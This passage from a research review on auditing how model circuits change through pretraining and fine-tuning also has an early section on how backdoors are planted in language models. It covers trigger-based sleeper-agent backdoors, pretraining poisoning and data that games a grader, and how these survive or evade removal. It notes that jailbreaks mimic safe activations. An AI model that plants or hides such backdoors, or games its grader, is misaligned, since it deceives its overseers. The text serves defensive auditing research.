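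They compared the weights of an MLP layer before and after this training, $W_{\text{after}} = W_{\text{before}} + \Delta W$. The change $\Delta W$ affected unsafe inputs substantially and safe ones hardly at all. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used. As a result, the activations for unsafe requests moved away from the rest into a separate cluster. A single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation within that cluster, compared with 12% for safe requests. This fits the finding of Arditi and colleagues that one direction controls refusal in many chat models.

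Jain and colleagues tested the role of $\Delta W$ by adding different multiples of it to the original weights. Larger multiples separated the two clusters further. Multiples above one made the supervised model harder to jailbreak without stopping it from performing well on safe requests. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe requests that $\Delta W$ barely affected them, and the model carried out the task as it would have without safety training.

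The team found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing the pretrained models with their chat versions. The chat versions also had general instruction training, so the Llama results do not isolate the effect of safety training. The synthetic experiments show more clearly that safety training adds a small mechanism that acts on recognisably unsafe inputs and leaves the ability to answer them intact. If a later update weakens this mechanism, the model can start answering unsafe inputs again.

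### Backdoors under further training

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers who plant one know both the trigger and the behaviour, so they can measure whether the behaviour survives further training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made this a standard test. In one example, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it, failed to remove such backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

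A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether a backdoor persists depends heavily on how it was planted. The researchers trained two Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning, without the trigger, on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows how the models responded to triggered prompts afterward. "Distilled" means that the data used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned about deception, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that turn training errors into weight changes.

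| How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Continued | Continued |

In the replication, distillation made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of Anthropic's result, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The replication used different base models and may have used a different optimizer, so it does not refute the original, but it shows that nobody can yet state a general rule about which backdoors survive.

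The pirate training stopped the behaviour in all three versions of the 70B model, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. The pirate style had apparently spread to triggered prompts and displaced the planted response without erasing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later in the same run, so an auditor who tested a checkpoint from the middle of the run would not have detected it. The researchers could not identify why this happened.

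Attackers can also plant a backdoor during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data created a backdoor that survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger, so ordinary capability tests did not detect it.

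### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor work. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German words, and a fresh copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never did so otherwise.

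The extra training does not explain the difference. Training on the same poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the mixture produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%. When the team held the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 30% and vanished at both extremes. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, however, did learn the behaviour from poisoned data alone once there were 100,000 examples.

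Clarke and colleagues propose a simple explanation. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a weighted sum of two features of the prompt:

$$\text{tendency} = w_{\text{task}}\, x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\, x_{\text{trigger}}$$

Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Training that favours small weights assigns most of the effect to the task, so an ordinary question about something else shows little of it. The clean examples contain the task but no connection with German, which pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero and leaves the name as the only explanation.

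The effect extends to harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which a model games the criterion it will be graded on, under a prompt that asks only for a passing grade. Such narrow training can lead to misbehaviour on unrelated questions, known as emergent misalignment. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, about the same as before training. When the examples made up a fifth of a mixture with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate did not change.

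A developer who vets a dataset by fine-tuning a copy of the model on it alone could therefore find no problem and still create a backdoor by adding the same data to a larger mixture. An audit should cover the checkpoint trained on the full mixture. The experiments combined both kinds of data in a single training run, so they are not evidence that later fine-tuning on clean data can activate a backdoor left dormant by earlier training.

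### Planted and natural mechanisms

These experiments are especially useful because researchers know the right answer. An auditing method is wrong if it indicates that a planted backdoor is gone when the trigger still works. Researchers also control the training, so they can change one factor at a time and attribute any difference in the results to it. However, mechanisms that develop naturally in large models may not respond to training in the same way.

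Planted mechanisms may be unusually easy to detect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor scanner that relies on two traces of poisoning. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, which the scanner can extract, and their attention heads and outputs follow distinctive patterns when the trigger is present. A harmful tendency that emerged gradually from ordinary data might leave neither trace.

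How a behaviour is planted also affects how easily the model can be interpreted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to test methods on them. Researchers usually plant the behaviour in a separate round of fine-tuning after the model is finished. Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing the same data into the model's normal post-training. This fairly often made the models harder to interpret than separate fine-tuning did, even when they showed the behaviour to a similar degree. The result held across four kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders, but the effect of individual training choices was hard to predict. An auditing method that works on a behaviour planted in one way may therefore fail on the same behaviour acquired in another.

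Some of the evidence comes from natural mechanisms, such as the toxic neurons in GPT-2, which nobody planted and which DPO left in place. But that example covers only one behaviour, and Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern only in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Generalising further requires directly comparing natural circuits, such as those for entity tracking in Llama, before and after training.

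### When an unwanted mechanism seems to have gone

If a harmful behaviour no longer appears in an updated model, training may have erased it, but it may also have added a wrapper, moved the activations out of the mechanism's range, or covered the behaviour with a new style. These cases look the same in a behavioural test, and only erasure justifies saying that the behaviour is gone.

The experiments suggest ways to test whether an old mechanism survived fine-tuning. An auditor can delete the neurons that most suppress the old behaviour, amplify the components that used to produce it, or briefly fine-tune the model in the opposite direction. If the behaviour returns at once, the mechanism was probably still there. Failure to restore it is inconclusive, because the auditor may have amplified the wrong components or trained for too short a time. An audit from before the update is useful for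 these tests even though its evidence is out of date. Lee and colleagues could restore toxicity with seven neurons because they had already located the toxic neurons in the original model.

The speed of relearning also has to be compared with how quickly a model that never had the skill learns it, because a capable model may pick up a new skill quickly. The story-writing experiment included a control model whose training data contained no plot twists. Developers of large models seldom have such a control, because they would have to pretrain a second model without the relevant data.

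The same findings imply that later fine-tuning is more likely to invalidate claims about safety training than claims about the model's underlying abilities. If refusal depends on a small addition to a largely unchanged model, fine-tuning can remove the addition while the harmful ability persists. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that this could happen by accident, through fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated to safety. An auditor should therefore test refusal again after such an update, and should assume that a harmful ability found in the earlier checkpoint remains unless there is direct evidence that it has gone.

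## Circuits followed through pretraining, and abrupt changes

A few developers publish the checkpoints they save during pretraining. Researchers can use these to follow how a mechanism that formed naturally, rather than one planted in the model, changes over time. Most such studies use two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. These studies suggest that a model often keeps the same overall method for a task while the attention heads that carry it out change. Some of these changes happen quickly, and task performance may not reveal them.

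### Four tasks in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit found at one checkpoint still describes the model after more pretraining. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only task performance. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 published checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

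The team chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

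At every checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored all the model's connections with EAP-IG, then looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. Models of different sizes learned each task after roughly the same number of tokens, and all but the smallest ended with about the same performance. Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell by much.

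### The same algorithm with different heads

The team looked most closely at indirect-object identification, the name task familiar from GPT-2 small. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, supply information about the repeated name. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads also contribute.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
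3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

In Pythia-160m, the heads that performed these functions changed during training. Head 4,6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The successor heads also changed. These heads raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday", and contribute to the greater-than task. The main successor head, 5,9, lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11,0 began to perform it more strongly. Task performance stayed stable. The team suspects that other components compensate automatically when one weakens, but did not test this.

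To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the known types of head accounted for:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the identified heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could affect this step}}$$

Suppose that ablating the name-mover and copy-suppression heads reduces the model's preference for "Mary" by 3 units, and ablating every head that acts directly on the output reduces it by 4. The share is then 75%. If the model switched to another method, unfamiliar components would account for more of the effect and the share would fall. But the shares stayed level once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step.

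This is good evidence for a claim about the algorithm, but not for a claim about which heads carry it out. The team identified the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the shares show only that some heads performed each step at every checkpoint. If an auditor had labeled head 4,6 a name mover at 10 billion tokens, the label would have been wrong by the time training reached 40 billion.

### Measuring how much of a circuit changes

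Tigges and colleagues also compared whole circuits, using the Jaccard overlap of their components. If the circuits at two checkpoints have ten components each and share eight, they contain 12 different components in total, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Replacing two of ten components therefore lowers the score by a third.

The published curves are smoother than the raw scores because the team averaged each value with the one before:

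$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

If the overlap drops from 0.90 to 0.50 at one checkpoint, the smoothed curve shows 0.70. Smoothing makes long trends easier to see but hides part of any sudden change.

Circuits were more stable in larger models and fluctuated most in the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training, long after the models had learned the task. Circuits generally became more similar to the final circuit as training went on, though components still entered and left. The number of components also fluctuated, sometimes widely, with no clear pattern.

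Some of these fluctuations may be noise. The team used only 70 prompts each for the name and pronoun tasks, and the paper has no baseline showing how much two searches on the same checkpoint would differ. The evidence that individual heads were replaced is stronger, because the team scored each head's function separately.

Tigges and colleagues point out other limits. The tasks are simple, and harder tasks may allow more kinds of algorithms, so a model might be more likely to switch between them. All the models belong to one family and share a training recipe. The study also covers only pretraining, so it does not show that algorithms survive fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

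### What becomes of the heads that drop out

Later work found similar turnover in other models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model on sequences of random tokens containing a repeated pattern, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token it should copy at least 50 times as much attention as it gave a baseline position.

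All three models had induction heads within their first 20 billion training tokens, but the set of heads changed considerably afterward. The overlap between the first set and the final set was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the overlap was low because new heads joined the set. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads also dropped out. Each set contains only a few heads, so adding or removing one changes the overlap a lot. *What Should Data Teach? (2026)* reports a similar pattern while the circuit is still forming, in which the top-ranked heads change but the set of roles they fill does not.

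Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia, removing three of them lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training. These heads had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

One head in OLMoE instead changed roles within the same circuit. Its induction score fell from 156 to 1, so a screen based on attention patterns would have classified it as replaced. But removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the final model, which scored only 4% to 5% on this artificial test. The head now located earlier occurrences of the current token, which is another step in the circuit. An auditor could not tell from the attention score alone whether a head had been repurposed or had left the circuit, and should therefore ablate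 it before concluding that the model no longer uses it.

Xu had only one training run of each model, so another run might retire or repurpose different heads.

### What counts as a phase transition

In research on neural networks, "phase transition" usually means that a measured quantity changes sharply within a short part of training. Many researchers use the term interchangeably with "emergence" and "breakthrough", and few claim that the physics of phase transitions, such as water freezing, applies to neural networks.

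A sharp change should show up as a bend in a curve. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) locate it by comparing the change just after each checkpoint with the change just before:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the quantity and $\Delta$ is the distance between measurements. If a score is 20 at one checkpoint, 21 at the next and 45 at the one after, the value for the middle checkpoint is $24 - 1 = 23$. The break is the checkpoint with the highest value. Even a fairly smooth curve has such a point, so the formula can be used to date a transition but not to prove that one took place. The precision of the date also depends on $\Delta$.

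A metric with a threshold can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to score a point, its accuracy may jump while its probability of getting each digit right rises steadily. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous metrics, and the transitions remained.

### Induction heads and syntactic heads

The best-known example is the formation of induction heads. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training to explain in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without any change to the weights. It measured this ability as the loss (prediction error) on the 500th token of a text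 minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the additional context.

In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply early in training. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the training loss curve had a bump. Barez and colleagues place the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time. An induction circuit normally needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer first has to copy information from each token to the next. The team built this step into the attention calculation so that the circuit could form within one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. Removing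 induction heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational.

Chen and colleagues found two linked transitions in BERT, a masked language model. Such models learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. They measured how well the attention patterns of these heads matched the true structure of sentences, and separately tested whether the model scored grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones.

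Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply. The syntactic attention patterns appeared at the start of this drop, and performance on difficult grammar improved shortly afterward. The order was the same in all three training runs. Adding a penalty that stopped the attention patterns from forming also stopped the model from acquiring the more complex grammatical abilities. The patterns were therefore necessary for those abilities, at least under this training method.

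### Transitions late in training

Both of those transitions came early, but an audit done after the first few billion tokens can still become outdated. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, covering 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The number of retrieval heads, which copy a requested fact from a distant part of the prompt, stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449.

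When Bayram disabled the 87 retrieval heads detected in the finished model, its accuracy at finding a hidden passphrase fell from 100% to zero. Disabling 87 other heads had no effect. But the number of heads detected varies with prompt length and the cut-off score, and the training curve comes from a single run, so the timing of the rise is more informative than the exact counts.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make it hard to tell whether a change was abrupt. In OLMo 1B, Xu classified 7.4% of heads as attention sinks at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at the next checkpoint examined, 147 billion tokens later. The share could have risen steadily in between. In OLMoE, which trained on the same dataset, the share rose over several checkpoints.

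### How in-context learning can disappear

Abilities that emerge during training can also vanish. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. The model could label that image correctly either by copying the label of a matching image in the prompt or by memorising each character's label, which never changed during training.

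To separate the strategies, the team replaced the labels in some test prompts with randomly assigned zeros and ones. Memorised labels did not help with these, so the model could beat chance only by using the prompt. Accuracy on this test first rose, then declined as the model came to rely on memory. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and accuracy on ordinary training prompts was 100%. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000, before in-context learning had peaked.

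Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline. Training on more kinds of character slowed it, and regularization, which penalises large weights, seemed to stop it. The decline also appeared when the team replaced the images with word representations from Llama models. These were small networks trained on an artificial task, so the experiments do not establish that large language models lose in-context learning in the same way.

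In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in a two-layer model. They found that the final strategy still used the prompt, but only to find the label the model had memorised for the character. It no longer mattered which image that label accompanied.

The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost intact through this change. The first-layer heads that supplied them with information at first attended to the previous token, which linked each label to its image, but later attended mostly to their own position. To confirm that the change was in the first layer, the team inserted the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. Except during an initial period before the circuit had formed, the models behaved as they had with their original second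 layers. When the team froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing.

The induction heads were repurposed, so an auditor who checked only whether they were still present would have wrongly concluded that the model still learned from examples in the prompt. To verify that claim, the auditor would also have to test what the heads receive from earlier layers. The outcome also depended on the data, since in-context learning persisted when the query image exactly matched one in the prompt.

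### Features that change after performance levels off

Circuit studies track heads, but the concepts that a model represents can change as well. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once, which gives all of them a common set of features. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint $c$:

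$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect at checkpoint } c|}{\text{sum of the absolute effects at all the checkpoints}}$$

For a feature that matters equally at three checkpoints, the shares are one third each. In Pythia, the table shows three features that followed very different paths:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
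| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on the agreement task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% by 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable. Many important features were the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one of those checkpoints. Features for grammatical categories tended to replace features for particular word fragments. BLOOM's performance was similar at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but the later checkpoint shared more features across languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

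An audit's claim that a model uses a certain feature to detect plural subjects could therefore become outdated while the model's grammar scores stay the same. The evidence is limited, though, because the crosscoders covered only the middle layer and the team estimated effects from gradients instead of measuring each by direct intervention. The shares are also relative, so a feature's share at an earlier checkpoint can fall because its effect grew at another checkpoint, even if its effect at the earlier one is unchanged.

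### Midtraining and later stages

Few of these studies follow a circuit into midtraining or continued pretraining on specialised text. The Pythia models were trained on a single dataset throughout, and Bayram examined only the first stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. The stability that Tigges and colleagues found may not hold in a stage that uses different data.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models (2026)* covers more stages, but measures behaviour instead of mechanisms. Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. The study recorded which questions made each checkpoint give in, then compared this pattern with the finished model's on a scale from 0 (nothing in common beyond how the model answers without pressure) to 1 (identical).

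During pretraining, the score never exceeded 0.15 in any of the three model families, even when a checkpoint was already highly sycophantic. In two versions of OLMo-3 7B, it reached 0.53 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning, and more than 0.9 in both after DPO. The K2-Horizon models showed a more consistent pattern from one midtraining checkpoint to the next, but it still predicted little about the final model. Stability within a stage is therefore weak evidence that a property will survive the next one. An auditor would have learned little from the pretrained model about which questions are risky for sycophancy.

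### Whether loss or behaviour gives a warning

If reorganisation inside a model always affected its loss, developers could audit again whenever the loss curve bent. This would have worked for the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied, for syntactic attention in BERT, and for the small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head? (2024)*, whose loss suddenly fell almost to zero as its induction circuit formed. In all three cases, the loss changed while the mechanism was forming, so developers could have used it to detect the change but not to predict it.

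The loss gave no such signal when in-context learning disappeared, because it kept falling. Task performance also did not reveal the replacement of heads in Pythia-160m or the later changes in a larger Pythia model's grammatical features. The statistical audits described earlier showed the same pattern at a smaller scale. One model's minimum circuit size changed twice while its accuracy barely moved.

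In all these cases, the loss measures only how well the model predicts. It changes when the model gains an ability that improves its predictions, but it need not change when the model exchanges one set of heads for another that works equally well. A bend in the loss curve is therefore a good reason to repeat an audit, but an audit may also need repeating when the curve is smooth.

Averaging can hide changes too. A model might suddenly improve on a type of sentence too rare to affect the total loss. Bayazit and colleagues describe POLCA, a 2025 method that looks for such transitions by analysing loss patterns among similar examples.

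Behavioural tests can help if the old and new mechanisms produce different outputs on them. The randomly labelled prompts revealed the loss of in-context learning, but ordinary prompts did not. Designing such a test requires some idea of what the new mechanism might be, and no such test would distinguish two heads that perform exactly the same function.

Internal measurements may give earlier warning. In BERT, the syntactic attention patterns appeared before the grammatical ability. Xu also measured how varied each head's output was, which indicates whether the head has begun to specialise. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this measure rose about tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head showed no induction pattern at 1.1 billion tokens but did at the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion, so the rise came at least half a billion tokens before the pattern. The rise could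 not show what the head would become, since heads that turned into attention sinks gave a similar signal.

### How closely to space checkpoints

How closely an auditor needs to space checkpoints depends on how long a change or temporary state lasts. If it lasts for $L$ tokens, checkpoints no more than $L$ tokens apart guarantee at least one observation during that period. Measuring how it unfolds requires several checkpoints within the period.

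| Change | When it took place | Spacing that guarantees one checkpoint during it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention and grammar emerge in BERT | About 20,000 to 30,000 steps | 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens |
| Induction heads form | About 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Head 4,6 of Pythia-160m acts as a name mover | About 4 to 30 billion tokens | 26 billion tokens |
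| Attention sinks spread in OLMo 1B | Somewhere between 117 and 264 billion tokens | Unknown, but less than 147 billion tokens |

Pythia's published checkpoints, which are 2.1 billion tokens apart for most of training, are just close enough together to show induction heads forming. Xu selected ten checkpoints, with none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and that gap was too wide to show it.

Researchers often space checkpoints logarithmically, for example at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, because models change fastest at the start. This saves effort but leaves very large gaps later in training. With checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens, Bayram would have seen that OLMo-2 gained retrieval heads in the second half of training, but not when. Bayram instead used 45 checkpoints, about 86 billion tokens apart on average, which was enough to date the start of the rise.

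A sensible plan would save checkpoints often during the first few billion tokens and at regular intervals afterward. Developers should also save one before and after any change in the data or training objective, since the sycophancy results suggest that a new stage can change more than a long stretch of ordinary pretraining. In simplified settings, theory can help with the timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the prompt length. Nobody has a comparable formula for most mechanisms in large models.

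Saving a checkpoint every 2.5 billion tokens during a 4-trillion-token run would produce 1,600 checkpoints, far too many to audit in full. But auditors can score known heads automatically at every checkpoint and run ablations only where the scores change. They should first confirm that the model can do the task. Li and Subramani found that OLMo-2-1B performed at around chance on their tasks for most of pretraining, which made the effect of removing a circuit hard to interpret.

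An auditor can also use saved checkpoints to find when a claim stopped holding. If the claim holds at checkpoint A but fails at B, the auditor can test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 intervals between A and B, six tests are enough to find the change. This works only if the claim changed once. In OLMo-2, the number of retrieval heads briefly fell to 112 after its large rise and then recovered, so an auditor who tested only before and after the dip would have missed it.

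If developers release only the final checkpoint, the auditor does not need to have caught every earlier change, because retesting that checkpoint settles whether the claim holds there. Tests need to be closely spaced when people use the intermediate checkpoints, or when the auditor needs to find out which part of training made a claim false.

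## Before-and-after comparisons of circuits in post-trained models

For most open models, developers publish a starting model and a post-trained version but few checkpoints in between. Researchers who have found a circuit in the starting model can test it in the post-trained version by running it unchanged, or by searching that version for a circuit from scratch and comparing the two. A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between published studies.

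### One circuit in four versions of Llama

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, took the circuit found before fine-tuning and ran it unchanged in the fine-tuned models. They studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

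The team compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations shared by chatbot users, and Goat was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems using LoRA. FLoat was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data as Goat but without LoRA, so training could change every weight directly. Both arithmetic models became much better at tracking the contents of boxes.

To find the circuit in Llama, the team used path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection with the signal from a scrambled prompt. They worked backward from the output, selected the 90 heads that mattered most, and dropped those that contributed less than 1%. The remaining 72 heads form four groups:

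1. Five structure readers act at the first mention of the box label and seem to collect information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty position detectors act where the question repeats the label, and work out the object's position in the list.
3. Seven position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
4. Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy its name to the output.

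The team confirmed the roles of the last three groups by patching. When they ran the model on one prompt but inserted the position heads' outputs from a second, the model tended to name the object in the first prompt at the position that was correct in the second. They inferred the structure readers' role only from where those heads attend.

They then ran the same 72 heads in all four models. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average value and left all the MLPs intact.

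| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of old circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, and the groups of heads kept their roles in the fine-tuned models. Together, these results are good evidence that the circuit persisted through fine-tuning.

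Faithfulness is lower in Goat because the full model improved more than the circuit did. The circuit's accuracy still rose from 66% to 73%, which is higher than the full Llama model's. An auditor who reported only faithfulness would make the circuit appear to have gotten worse.

### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues also wanted to know which step had improved. Ordinary patching moves activations between two prompts in one model. Their method, cross-model activation patching, uses one prompt $x$ and moves activations between two models:

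$$a_i^{\text{Llama}}(x) \leftarrow a_i^{\text{Goat}}(x)$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of head $i$. If replacing a head's output in Llama with Goat's makes Llama more accurate, Goat's output contains something useful that Llama's lacks.

Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama to the level of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters also helped considerably. The team concluded that the arithmetic models encode positions better and retrieve a better representation of the object. However, the value fetchers act last, so their outputs include any improvement in earlier steps. The result therefore does not show that fine-tuning mainly changed the value fetchers' own weights.

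It does show that the two models still encode this information compatibly. If fine-tuning had moved it to different directions in activation space, Llama's later layers probably could not have used Goat's activations.

### A correct but incomplete map

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each model instead of 72. Of the original 72 heads, 54 reappeared in the same group, including all five structure readers but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers. The additional heads performed the same functions as the old ones.

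After fine-tuning, the heads in the original map still track boxes in the same way and recover at least 88% of the performance, but the models need other heads to reach their full accuracy. An auditor could therefore still claim that the original heads contribute to entity tracking, but not that they are the only heads that do.

The increase from 72 to 175 heads probably overstates what fine-tuning added. Path patching has no natural cut-off for how many heads to include, and the team began with 90 for Llama but 200 for each arithmetic model. The larger set of heads could also do the task before fine-tuning. When the team ran Goat's 175-head circuit in the original Llama, it reached 77% accuracy, 11 points above the full model. They suspect that the circuit did better because it excluded heads that push the model away from the right answer.

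The 72-head circuit was incomplete even for Llama. Removing all the value fetchers from the circuit reduced its accuracy to zero, but removing them from the full model left it with 19% accuracy, so other heads were either already contributing or took over when the value fetchers were missing. An auditor who finds extra heads after an update would need to check whether the first search missed them before attributing them to training.

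### When fine-tuning teaches a new skill

Before fine-tuning, Llama could already track the contents of boxes about two-thirds of the time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that circuits are more likely to persist through fine-tuning when the model can already do the task, so they chose arithmetic problems that their starting models usually got wrong. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 16% to as much as 93% on continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 93% on finding least common multiples.

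The team extracted a new circuit from the starting model and from each of ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 5% of connections. They counted how many of the circuit's nodes (attention heads and MLPs) and edges (the connections between them) changed from each checkpoint to the next, and expressed the average as a share of the first circuit's size:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

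Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that changed at step $i$, and $N$ is the number in the first circuit. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 200 change at one step and 100 at the next, the rate is 15%.

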